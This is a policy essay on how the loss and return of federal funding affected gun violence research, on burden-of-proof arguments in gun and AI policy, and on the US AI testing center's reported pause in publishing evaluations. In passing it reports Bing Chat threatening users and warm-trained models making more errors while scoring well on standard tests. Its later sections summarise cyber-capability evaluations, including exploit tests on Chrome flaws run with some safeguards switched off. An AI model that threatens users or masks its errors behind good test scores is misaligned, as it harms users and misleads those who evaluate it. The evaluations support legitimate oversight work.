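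Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed account of the timing in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*. They searched a large index of journals using 770 keyword combinations, screened the results by hand, and kept 448 papers in clinical sciences, 537 in life sciences and 812 in social and behavioral sciences, counting some papers in more than one group. For each year, they divided the number of gun papers by the total number of papers in the same disciplines. They then used joinpoint regression, which fits connected straight lines to the data and estimates the years in which the slope changes.

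For the three disciplines together, the share of papers about gun violence grew by 17.8% a year from 1984 to 1996. Growth then slowed to about 3% a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share fell by 8.4% a year from 2002 to 2011, then rose by 20.4% a year until 2018. The declines in life sciences and in social and behavioral sciences were significant. The decline in clinical sciences lasted only from 2004 to 2008, and its confidence interval just includes zero, so the results don't quite support the abstract's description of a significant decrease in every discipline.

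A fall of 8.4% a year over nine years cuts gun papers' share of total output by more than half. The number of gun papers in this sample probably fell too, contrary to Lott's claim. For that number to stay level, total output in the three disciplines would have had to more than double in those nine years, but it less than tripled between its lowest and highest years in the 38-year period.

The loss estimated from these growth rates depends on what would have happened without the rider. If gun violence had kept its 1996 share of the literature, there would have been nearly twice as many gun papers in 2011 as there actually were. If its share had kept growing at the pace of 1984 to 1996, there would have been about 21 times as many. The second assumption is surely wrong, since a new field can't grow by 18% a year indefinitely, but the data don't show when its growth would have slowed. "Nearly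 twice" is the more defensible figure, though even that attributes the whole decline to Congress.

The timing gives some reason for doubt, because the share began to fall only in 2002, six years after the rider. Chien and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects both the usual lag between a grant and its papers and the cumulative effect of the restriction. That is plausible, especially since the CDC kept funding some gun studies for a while. But the same lag makes it harder to blame lost grants for the slowdown in 1996. Gun homicides had also been falling since 1993, which may have made the subject seem less urgent. The model that located the turning points did not account for the number of gun deaths.

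Federal money is an even weaker explanation for the recovery, which began in clinical sciences around 2008 and in the three disciplines together around 2011, just as Congress was extending the rider to NIH. Obama's memorandum and the Sandy Hook shooting came later. The turning points are estimates and could be off by a year or two, but Congress did not appropriate dedicated money until the end of 2019. Private donors, universities and researchers' own interest must have contributed.

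Counts of researchers also give a mixed picture. Wiebe's *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* traces who introduced whom to public health research on guns. It counts "first-generation" authors, who started publishing on the subject without a senior co-author who had led a gun paper before. There were 14 by 1990, 31 by 2000, 48 by 2010 and 79 by 2020. Entry therefore stagnated but hardly collapsed, with 17 new first-generation authors in the 1990s and 17 in the 2000s. Few of them founded lasting research groups. Only 35% of the authors they brought in went on to bring in someone else, and most of the third generation appeared in the last few years. Alcorn found that only about a dozen researchers were publishing actively on gun violence in any given year.

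### When the money came back

If losing federal money reduced the amount of research, restoring the money should have increased it. John Lin, Megan Ranney and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study of grants, clinical trials and papers from 1985 to 2022. *Lifting of federal funding ban tied to increase in gun violence research* (Poitras, 2024) reports that CDC and NIH awarded about $149.5 million for research on preventing gun injuries from 2020 to 2022. Compared with 2017 to 2019, registered clinical trials rose by 90% and papers by 86%. *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research* (Yale Daily News) gives the funding in the earlier three years as $30 million, so funding rose fivefold while the number of papers slightly less than doubled.

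Much of that growth cannot have come from the new grants. Researchers who won grants in late 2020 had to recruit participants, collect and analyze data, and get through peer review, so few would have published their main results by 2022. The number of papers had also been rising by about a fifth each year since 2011, and that trend alone would account for most of an 86% increase over three years. Poitras mentions the rise in gun violence as another possible reason. Federal funding and publications are correlated, but many other things also rose over the same period.

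Nearly half of the papers (47%) reported no funding. Ranney argued that this shows federal support motivates even people who do not receive it. It could just as well show that researchers can produce many papers without a grant, at least when they use existing records. A trial of a program to prevent shootings, however, requires paying staff and following participants for months or years. The 90% rise in trials is therefore better evidence for the effect of funding than the rise in papers. Counting papers probably understates what researchers lost after 1996.

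The same team's *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* breaks the funding down by agency and gives these annual averages for 2020 to 2022:

| Agency | Funding per year | Papers per year | Funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $33.5 million | 41.3 | $810,000 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | $16.3 million | 13 | $1,250,000 |
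| National Institute of Justice | $2.06 million | 7.3 | $280,000 |
| National Science Foundation | $1.0 million | 2.5 | $400,000 |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | $0.8 million | 1 | $800,000 |

The total is about $53.7 million a year. The paper's text gives it as $536,600, but this is a unit error, because the table is in hundreds of thousands of dollars. The NIH and CDC figures match the three-year totals in the team's earlier study.

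Congress had set aside only $25 million a year for gun injury research at the CDC and NIH, but the two agencies spent about twice that. Most of the difference came from NIH, which can pay for gun studies out of its general budget if they do well in peer review. Even so, Boston Children's Hospital's *New study highlights the need for an investment in firearm injury prevention* (2025) reports that research on gun injuries gets much less federal money than research on other major dangers to children's health.

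At these costs per paper, the $2.6 million originally cut could have paid for roughly two to nine papers a year, or somewhat less than twice as many after adjusting for inflation since 1996. These costs are probably overestimates, because many of the new grants had yet to produce papers. By comparison, the three disciplines in Chien and colleagues' study averaged about 43 gun papers a year. The direct loss was therefore probably noticeable but not enormous. Estimates of a much larger loss depend on assumptions about how much the field would have grown and how many more researchers would have entered it.

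Funding also affected what researchers studied, which a count of all gun papers would not show. The National Institute of Justice kept funding gun research throughout, but it is part of a justice department and naturally studies crime. Only 7% of the papers it supported between 1985 and 2022 dealt with suicide, compared with 57% of those supported by the health agencies. When CDC withdrew, research on suicide, which accounts for more than half of American gun deaths, lost much more of its federal support than research on homicide did.

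### What remained unknown

Legislators need answers to policy questions more than they need papers. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the evidence on guns in its 2004 report *Firearms and Violence*. It could not tell whether laws that make it easier to carry a concealed gun raise or lower violent crime, because small changes to the statistical models changed the results. Chien and colleagues note that another review the following year found insufficient evidence to determine whether any of the gun laws it examined worked.

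Lack of money does not fully explain this, because the committee had many studies of concealed-carry laws and their findings conflicted. Researchers had studied these laws more than almost any other gun policy, partly because Lott's claim that they reduce crime had provoked so many replies.

The fullest later assessment is RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy*, which Morral, Ramchand and colleagues (2018) began and RAND has since updated four times. It includes only studies designed to isolate a law's effect, and grades the evidence for each effect separately. The two lowest grades are for effects that no acceptable study has examined and effects on which the studies are inconclusive. This table gives RAND's 2018 rules for the three higher grades and the number of effects at each grade in the latest edition, as listed in Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*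 (2026).

| Grade | What it requires | Effects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | At least three studies pointing the same way, from at least two independent data sets, or one rigorous experiment | 9 |
| Moderate | At least two studies with significant effects in the same direction, and no contradiction from equally strong studies | 7 |
| Limited | At least one sound study with a significant effect, even if others were uncertain | 10 |

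The nine effects with supportive evidence come from just four kinds of law. Child-access prevention laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among the young. Higher minimum ages for buying a gun reduce young people's firearm suicides. Stand-your-ground laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat, increase homicides. Shall-issue laws, which require officials to grant a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria, also increase homicides. The National Research Council could not settle the effect of shall-issue laws, but researchers later had two more decades of data and better methods.

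RAND looks at 18 kinds of policy and roughly eight kinds of outcome, from suicide to effects on the gun industry, which makes about 144 combinations. The 26 findings fall into only about 15 of them. Napoletano's article may leave out a few of the weaker results, so the true number is probably a little higher. For most combinations, the evidence is either inconclusive or missing. In an earlier edition, RAND warned against treating such gaps as evidence that the laws don't work, since the laws "might well be quite effective".

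RAND describes its grades as a ranking of the evidence within gun research, not as a measure of absolute confidence. The grades also depend on how many people have studied a question. A law with a large effect but only one good study can get no higher than "limited" unless that study is an experiment, which states rarely run with gun laws.

The gaps are widest where gun owners have most at stake. Napoletano notes major gaps on defensive gun use, hunting and recreation, and the gun industry. One of the main objections to child-access laws is that a locked gun is less useful against an intruder, but according to RAND, nobody had rigorously evaluated how these laws affect defensive gun use as of 2019. Even if that objection is right, its supporters have no good study to cite. Three decades after Kates and his co-authors complained of this neglect, the benefits of guns are still among the least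 studied parts of the subject.

The number of usable studies of gun policies was growing quickly before the new federal grants could have produced results. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) counted 123, about twice as many as two years earlier.

### What more money could not have fixed

The United States has 50 states, and each changes a given gun law at most once or twice in a generation. A researcher studying such a law compares how death rates changed in the states that adopted it with how they changed elsewhere. If six states adopted the law, there are six events to learn from, and a larger grant can't add more. Death rates also vary for other reasons, so an effect of a few percent can easily go undetected. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* identifies this shortage of data as a difficulty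 for any causal study of state gun laws, and an even greater one for studies of several laws in combination. States often pass gun laws in packages, which makes it hard to tell which law caused a change in death rates.

Mass shootings are the extreme case. They dominate public debate about guns, but they are so rare that even a law that prevented a third of them might not show a clear effect for many years.

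States also differ in how they enforce the same law. One may train its police to use it, while another does little. Rosanna Smart, who helped direct the RAND project, told The Trace (2024) that such differences make it hard to predict what would happen if another state adopted the law. More funding could pay for studies of how each state applies its law, but the differences between states would remain.

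Funding more studies of the same kind might not have produced reliable answers. RAND's *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* warns that many results from even the best studies rest on statistical methods that find effects too readily, and that other models have too little statistical power to detect real effects. More studies using those methods would have produced more false findings along with the true ones. Better-funded researchers might have noticed the problem sooner, though, because research on improving methods also needs funding.

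Money could have helped most by paying for better data. Hoch, Nabel and colleagues explain in *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials* (2026) that many older studies compared states in a single year, partly because researchers lacked good records of how each state's laws had changed over time. Compiling those records took years of tedious legal work but no new science, and a federal agency could have funded it in the 1990s.

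Million, Bossaller and Gidakovic (2025), in *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, interviewed 15 people who work on or support gun violence research and found that they drew on 43 sources of data. Hospitals have records of a victim's injuries, the police have records of the crime, and social workers have records of the family, but these are rarely linked. One interviewee had tried for years to get gun violence data from their own state, and spoke with some envy of Colorado, which employs a data scientist and links its records. Some of the obstacles are legal, such as medical privacy rules and the Tiahrt Amendments' limits on gun traces, and a larger research budget would not have removed them.

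The clearest gap in the basic facts is the number of nonfatal gun injuries. Some victims never go to a hospital, and hospitals don't always record that a wound came from a gun. In 2023, RAND could estimate only that between 50,000 and 150,000 Americans a year receive hospital care for a nonfatal gun injury.

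## What happens to policy when the evidence is missing?

Legislators voted on gun policy even when questions about guns remained unanswered. How missing evidence affects policy depends largely on the burden of proof, meaning which side has to produce evidence before it can get its way.

### The burden of proof

Most products are legal until a legislature or an agency restricts them. Guns and AI models are largely in this position in the United States. Anyone who wants a new restriction has to make the case for it, so a lack of studies helps people who prefer the current law. That can include supporters of gun control, since California already has many gun laws and anyone who wants to repeal one also has to argue without good studies.

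New medicines are in the opposite position. A drug company cannot sell one until it has persuaded regulators that the drug is safe and works, so even a harmless drug stays off the market if a trial is missing. The lost sales give the company a reason to pay for research.

Some AI developers have applied similar caution to themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. If the models could not help, those safeguards prevent no attacks and probably block some biologists' legitimate questions.

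A simple example shows how much a study can be worth to lawmakers. Suppose a rule costs 10, in any unit, and prevents damage worth 20 if a suspected harm is real, but achieves nothing if it is not. Lawmakers think there is a 60% chance that the harm is real. Adopting the rule at once is worth 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2 on average. If they wait for a perfect study, they adopt the rule only if the harm is real, which is worth 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 6 on average, or 4 more than acting without the study.

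If the chance is 40%, acting at once would lose 2 on average, so sensible lawmakers do nothing and get 0. With the study, they can expect 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the study again adds 4.

Now suppose the law forbids the rule until lawmakers are 90% certain of the harm. If they are only 60% certain, they cannot act without the study, so blocking it loses the full 6. Suppose instead that the law imposes the rule unless someone disproves the harm. At 40% certainty, blocking the study leaves in place a rule that loses 2 on average, when the study would have brought a gain of 4, so the loss is again 6. The table gives the average loss from blocking the study in each case.

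| Burden of proof | 60% chance of harm | 40% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers may follow the odds | 4 | 4 |
| No rule until they are 90% certain of the harm | 6 | 4 |
| Rule applies unless someone disproves the harm | 4 | 6 |

These totals don't show who pays. Suppose an industry bears the cost of the rule and the public gets the benefit. Under the 90% requirement, with a 60% chance of harm, the study would cost the industry 6 on average and bring the public 12, so the industry is better off if nobody carries it out. Under the cautious law, with a 40% chance of harm, the industry pays 10 without the study and 4 on average with it, so it has good reason to fund the research. The public's expected benefit under this law is 8 with or without the study.

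Real studies are slow and can be wrong, which reduces their value. Legislatures also seldom have to meet a formal standard of proof. A federal agency has to defend its regulations in court with reasons and a record, but Congress can pass a law based on a hunch. How much evidence a bill needs depends mostly on how much its members can persuade each other to demand.

### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

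In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set safety requirements for developers of the most expensive AI models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

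*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements about evidence and AI policy, including these three. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little, because nobody has past data to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence for the risks behind "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter policies on weaker evidence.

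Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get, because what exists now is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose, so evidence can go missing even if no legislature cuts a research budget. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury.

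Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtler biases remain in the words and ideas it associates with different people. Rare disasters are hard to study because a clean record is weak evidence that one won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because of that record.

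Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including registration of the most capable models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

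Complying with process rules has costs, which the paper doesn't estimate. It calls the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" and points out that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items. Another objection, which House Republicans raised about gun data in 2015, is that information collected now will justify stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that people in a democracy hardly need protection from knowing what they consume. That is a good answer for the public, but it gives no reason to cooperate to a company that expects the information to be damaging.

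The two camps have since moved closer together. Bommasani and the same co-authors now argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, with public disclosure of whether the developer paid the testers or could stop them from reporting bad results. They also want developers to tell the public, not just governments, how they manage risks. Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards to study them can face a ban or a lawsuit, and the group wants legal protection for those who do so in good faith. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, likewise asks policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting" by frontier developers.

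Casper and colleagues complained that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta, that regulation might affect. The group of seventeen has since listed such ties. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model.

### Acting early and locking in mistakes

AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to AI's risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

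Rules based on computing power show how an early choice can go wrong. Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected when they set it. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well, at least for process rules, where a mistake mostly means extra paperwork.

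The damage from a mistaken rule depends on how easily a government can undo it. In the earlier example, suppose the study takes half the period in which the rule would be useful, and the costs and benefits are spread evenly over time. At a 60% chance of harm, waiting for the study is now worth 3. Acting at once and never reconsidering is worth 2. Acting at once and repealing the rule if the study finds no harm is worth 4, with 1 from the first half and 3 from the second.

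The risk of locking in errors is therefore a good reason to wait when repeal is unlikely, but a weak one when lawmakers will actually reconsider the rule. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that they will, as Congress's yearly renewals of the Dickey Amendment show. If the study took more than two-thirds of the period, even a permanent rule would be better than waiting.

For AI, some of the evidence may appear only after release. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A regulator who blocked releases only with proof of harm, and looked for that proof in those scores, would have allowed their release.

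According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to collect more information about AI by introducing measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting. These measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful the information will be.

### Does evidence change what legislators do?

Society loses something from a blocked study only if someone would have acted on its findings. The worked example assumes that someone would have, which is doubtful in the case of guns.

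Research can change policy under good conditions. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited a random selection of Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session about experiments in which reminder letters had increased tax payments. After 15 to 24 months, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points. In a separate experiment on early childhood programs, officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn a study's results. Most then moved their estimates toward the study's findings, but about a quarter did not change them.

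Reminder letters are cheap and meet little political opposition. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitations alone probably raised adoption by about four points. A similar approach may work in Washington. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a program that matches researchers with congressional offices, and reports that a randomized trial found an effect on the use of research in legislation. In the pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, all on children and young people, a subject on which members of both parties probably welcome help.

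The parties cite different research on contested subjects. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, examined about 49,000 congressional committee documents and 191,000 from ideological think tanks. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science under Democratic control as under Republican control. Of the papers that committee documents cited at least twice, 31% were cited under both parties, compared with about 59% expected if party made no difference. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank that both wrote about the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them, with one in common. The left-leaning one cited several studies of how the gains and losses are distributed, while the other cited almost only studies of employment.

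Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government. They found that 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. More gun research would have met the same distrust. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, because a committee can learn from a study without citing it, or cite one to justify a decision it has already made. Scientists are also mostly Democrats and may choose questions that interest Democrats more.

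State gun laws suggest that the party in power can influence policy more than research findings do. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that a single mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the state the following year. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled. There was no significant effect on new laws under Democratic control, or on laws that tighten restrictions. Legislators learn very little from one more shooting about which laws work, so their responses probably came from what they already believed.

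States enacted nearly 3,200 gun laws between 1990 and 2014, according to Poliquin, almost 50 times the number of studies that RAND's first review could draw on. The shortage of research did not freeze gun policy, although the burden of proof argument predicts that it would. Some states loosened their laws and others, such as California, tightened theirs, all without good evidence of what the changes would do. Little research reaches the public debate either. *Firearm Violence and Health in Policymaker Discourse*, a study of social media posts by Pennsylvania legislators, found that they concentrated on mass shootings and were vague about causes and solutions.

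Even so, research can shape the details of a law. A 2014 California law lets courts temporarily bar a dangerous person from having guns. *The origins of California's gun violence restraining order law* (Tomsich, Pear and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs its history from interviews with six people involved in its passage. A couple whose daughter had died in a shooting in 2001 came across a similar law in Connecticut and took the idea to officials. As late as 2012, other advocates and legislative staff saw no need for such a law.

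The only evaluation of the Connecticut law at the time had found that almost 80% of the people who lost their guns under it had no history of a diagnosed mental illness. Scholars and advocates who met in 2013 to discuss whether mental illness causes gun violence also concluded that it explains very little of it. So the bill's supporters wrote it around dangerous behavior instead of diagnosis. It passed soon after a gunman killed six people near the University of California, Santa Barbara. Research seems to have helped shape the bill's contents, although the shooting seems to have determined when it passed. The memories of six participants are thin support for this account.

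Comparisons between states also link the use of evidence to whether laws pass and how strong they are. *A comparative content analysis of newspaper coverage about extreme risk protection order* found that in states that passed a law like California's, 16.9% of articles about such laws cited evidence on how they work, compared with 6.7% in states that did not. Apollonio and Bero (2009), in *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, studied workplace smoking laws in six states and found that the stronger laws had followed testimony with more discussion of science. Neither study shows whether the evidence or the political support came first, and advocates may bring more evidence when they already expect to win.

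AI policy may be easier than gun policy in one respect, because positions have not fully settled along party lines. Newsom and Lofgren are Democrats, and so is the state senator who wrote the bill they opposed. But Democratic and Republican legislators rarely cite the same research on computing. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that only 6.7% of the papers it studied were cited by both parties, about half the share expected by chance. For computer science, the rate was only 20% to 25% of what chance would produce.

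The papers that both sides cite tend to be older and unusually prominent, which suggests that agreement comes after evidence has had time to build up, and AI research may not get that time. Furnas and colleagues found that the science cited by congressional committees was about eight years old on average. At that average, a committee in 2026 would be citing papers from about 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

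## Have political limits reached the US government's own AI testing?

Published research on AI can take years, but a government testing center can examine a model before its public release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center, could in principle tell legislators within weeks what a new model can do and how well its safeguards hold, provided it is free to report what it finds. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has still posted three since then, all of Chinese models.

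### From safety institute to industry contact

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute published some results anyway. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, reported on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. NIST's list of CAISI news still includes that joint test, but it includes no later evaluation devoted to an American model.

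The institute also had a leading role in security testing across government. In November 2024 it announced TRAINS, a task force to bring together federal experts on AI and national security (NIST, 2024).

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. In March 2025, WIRED reported that new instructions to the institute's partner scientists had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The scientists could still study fairness, but they now knew that the agency had other priorities.

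In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) said the new center would be "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. This role is in some tension with testing the same companies' products, but CAISI needs to stay on good terms with them because it tests their unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

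CAISI kept testing AI models, though many had expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, said in the announcement that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding the most capable models.

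Fall had only just taken over from Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out in April after four days in the job. Axios doesn't give a reason. Fall resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

### Executive Order 14409 and the order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it is about protecting computer systems from attackers who use AI. Its third section gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

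Developers of such models can voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says explicitly that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. Merve Hickok criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) but accepts that few people would object to its cybersecurity measures on their own.

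The order does not mention CAISI, and nothing in it forbids CAISI to publish. The agencies in charge must consult NIST's director and several White House officials, but those agencies are responsible for the benchmarking. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's work extends to biological and chemical weapons.

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had separately directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI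 was expected to keep testing and to work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the direction, telling the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. If the pause was meant to last only until the benchmarking process was ready, it should have ended around August 1, when the 60 days ran out.

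On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to object. He cited the Journal for "reports" of the direction, so even a senator from the president's party was relying on a newspaper to learn what the White House had told a federal agency.

In a letter from his office (2026), Senator Budd supports the goal of protecting critical systems and calls NSA's expertise essential. He asks the administration to let CAISI work alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish. He argues that open findings help companies and outside researchers build better models and tests. He also praises CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and both evaluations he cites are of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. His argument supports reports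 on American models too, but an administration could satisfy much of it by publishing only its evaluations of Chinese models.

Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, and may let the director decide only which models count as covered.

In August, Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

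The administration then changed the center's name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists evaluating both "U.S. and adversary" systems among the center's duties, but does not list publishing the results.

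In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center. An informal arrangement like this leaves the center inside the Commerce Department on paper, so Congress has no reorganization to approve or reject.

### What the center has published since June

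NIST's pages show that the center has published model evaluations since it became CAISI, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The table lists these evaluations. The findings come from NIST's pages, except for the third, which comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the last, which comes from *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

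| Published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
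| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Far below the best American models at cyberattacks, but above GLM-5.2 |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can run a copy. All six evaluations are of Chinese models. The center published three in the year before the reported pause and three in the two months from mid-July to mid-September, so it began publishing these evaluations faster.

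The center has also kept publishing practical guides under its new name, including advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. It is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model. NIST issued a separate draft in August to help organizations design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

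The pause therefore either did not apply to reports on Chinese models or applied to them for only a few weeks. Its effect on reports about American models is harder to judge. CAISI had not published an evaluation devoted to an American model before June either, so the White House may have stopped reports that were about to appear, or merely confirmed CAISI's existing practice. The agreements signed in May gave CAISI more American models to report on, which makes the first possibility more serious.

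The reports themselves look sound. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its tests, gives margins of error, and reproduces two of the developer's scores to check that CAISI had set up the model correctly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In its own published work, UK AISI reached the same conclusion on short tasks.

These reports do include American models, for comparison. One test in the GLM-5.2 assessment gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI tested both American models with some of their safeguards switched off to see their full ability.

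CAISI and UK AISI made a similar comparison in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution through any of the 41 Chrome flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A careful reader can learn a good deal about American AI from these figures.

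### How accurate reports can mislead

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Suppose it tested every car but released results only for imports, with a few American cars for comparison. Each published rating could be correct, but a buyer would have no way to find out which American cars were dangerous.

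Much the same happens when a report uses an American model as a yardstick. CAISI concluded from the Chrome test and others that GLM-5.2 was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". An assessment of Mythos Preview could have used the same 57.2% to show that an American company had built a model unusually good at breaking into software. The first version would reassure a legislator worried about Chinese competition, while the second would alarm one worried about cyberattacks.

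A report on Mythos Preview would also have addressed different questions. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of several Anthropic and OpenAI models, but not with those of Mythos Preview. The omission was reasonable, because Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview and the report was about GLM-5.2. However, the report doesn't show how well Mythos Preview's safeguards hold.

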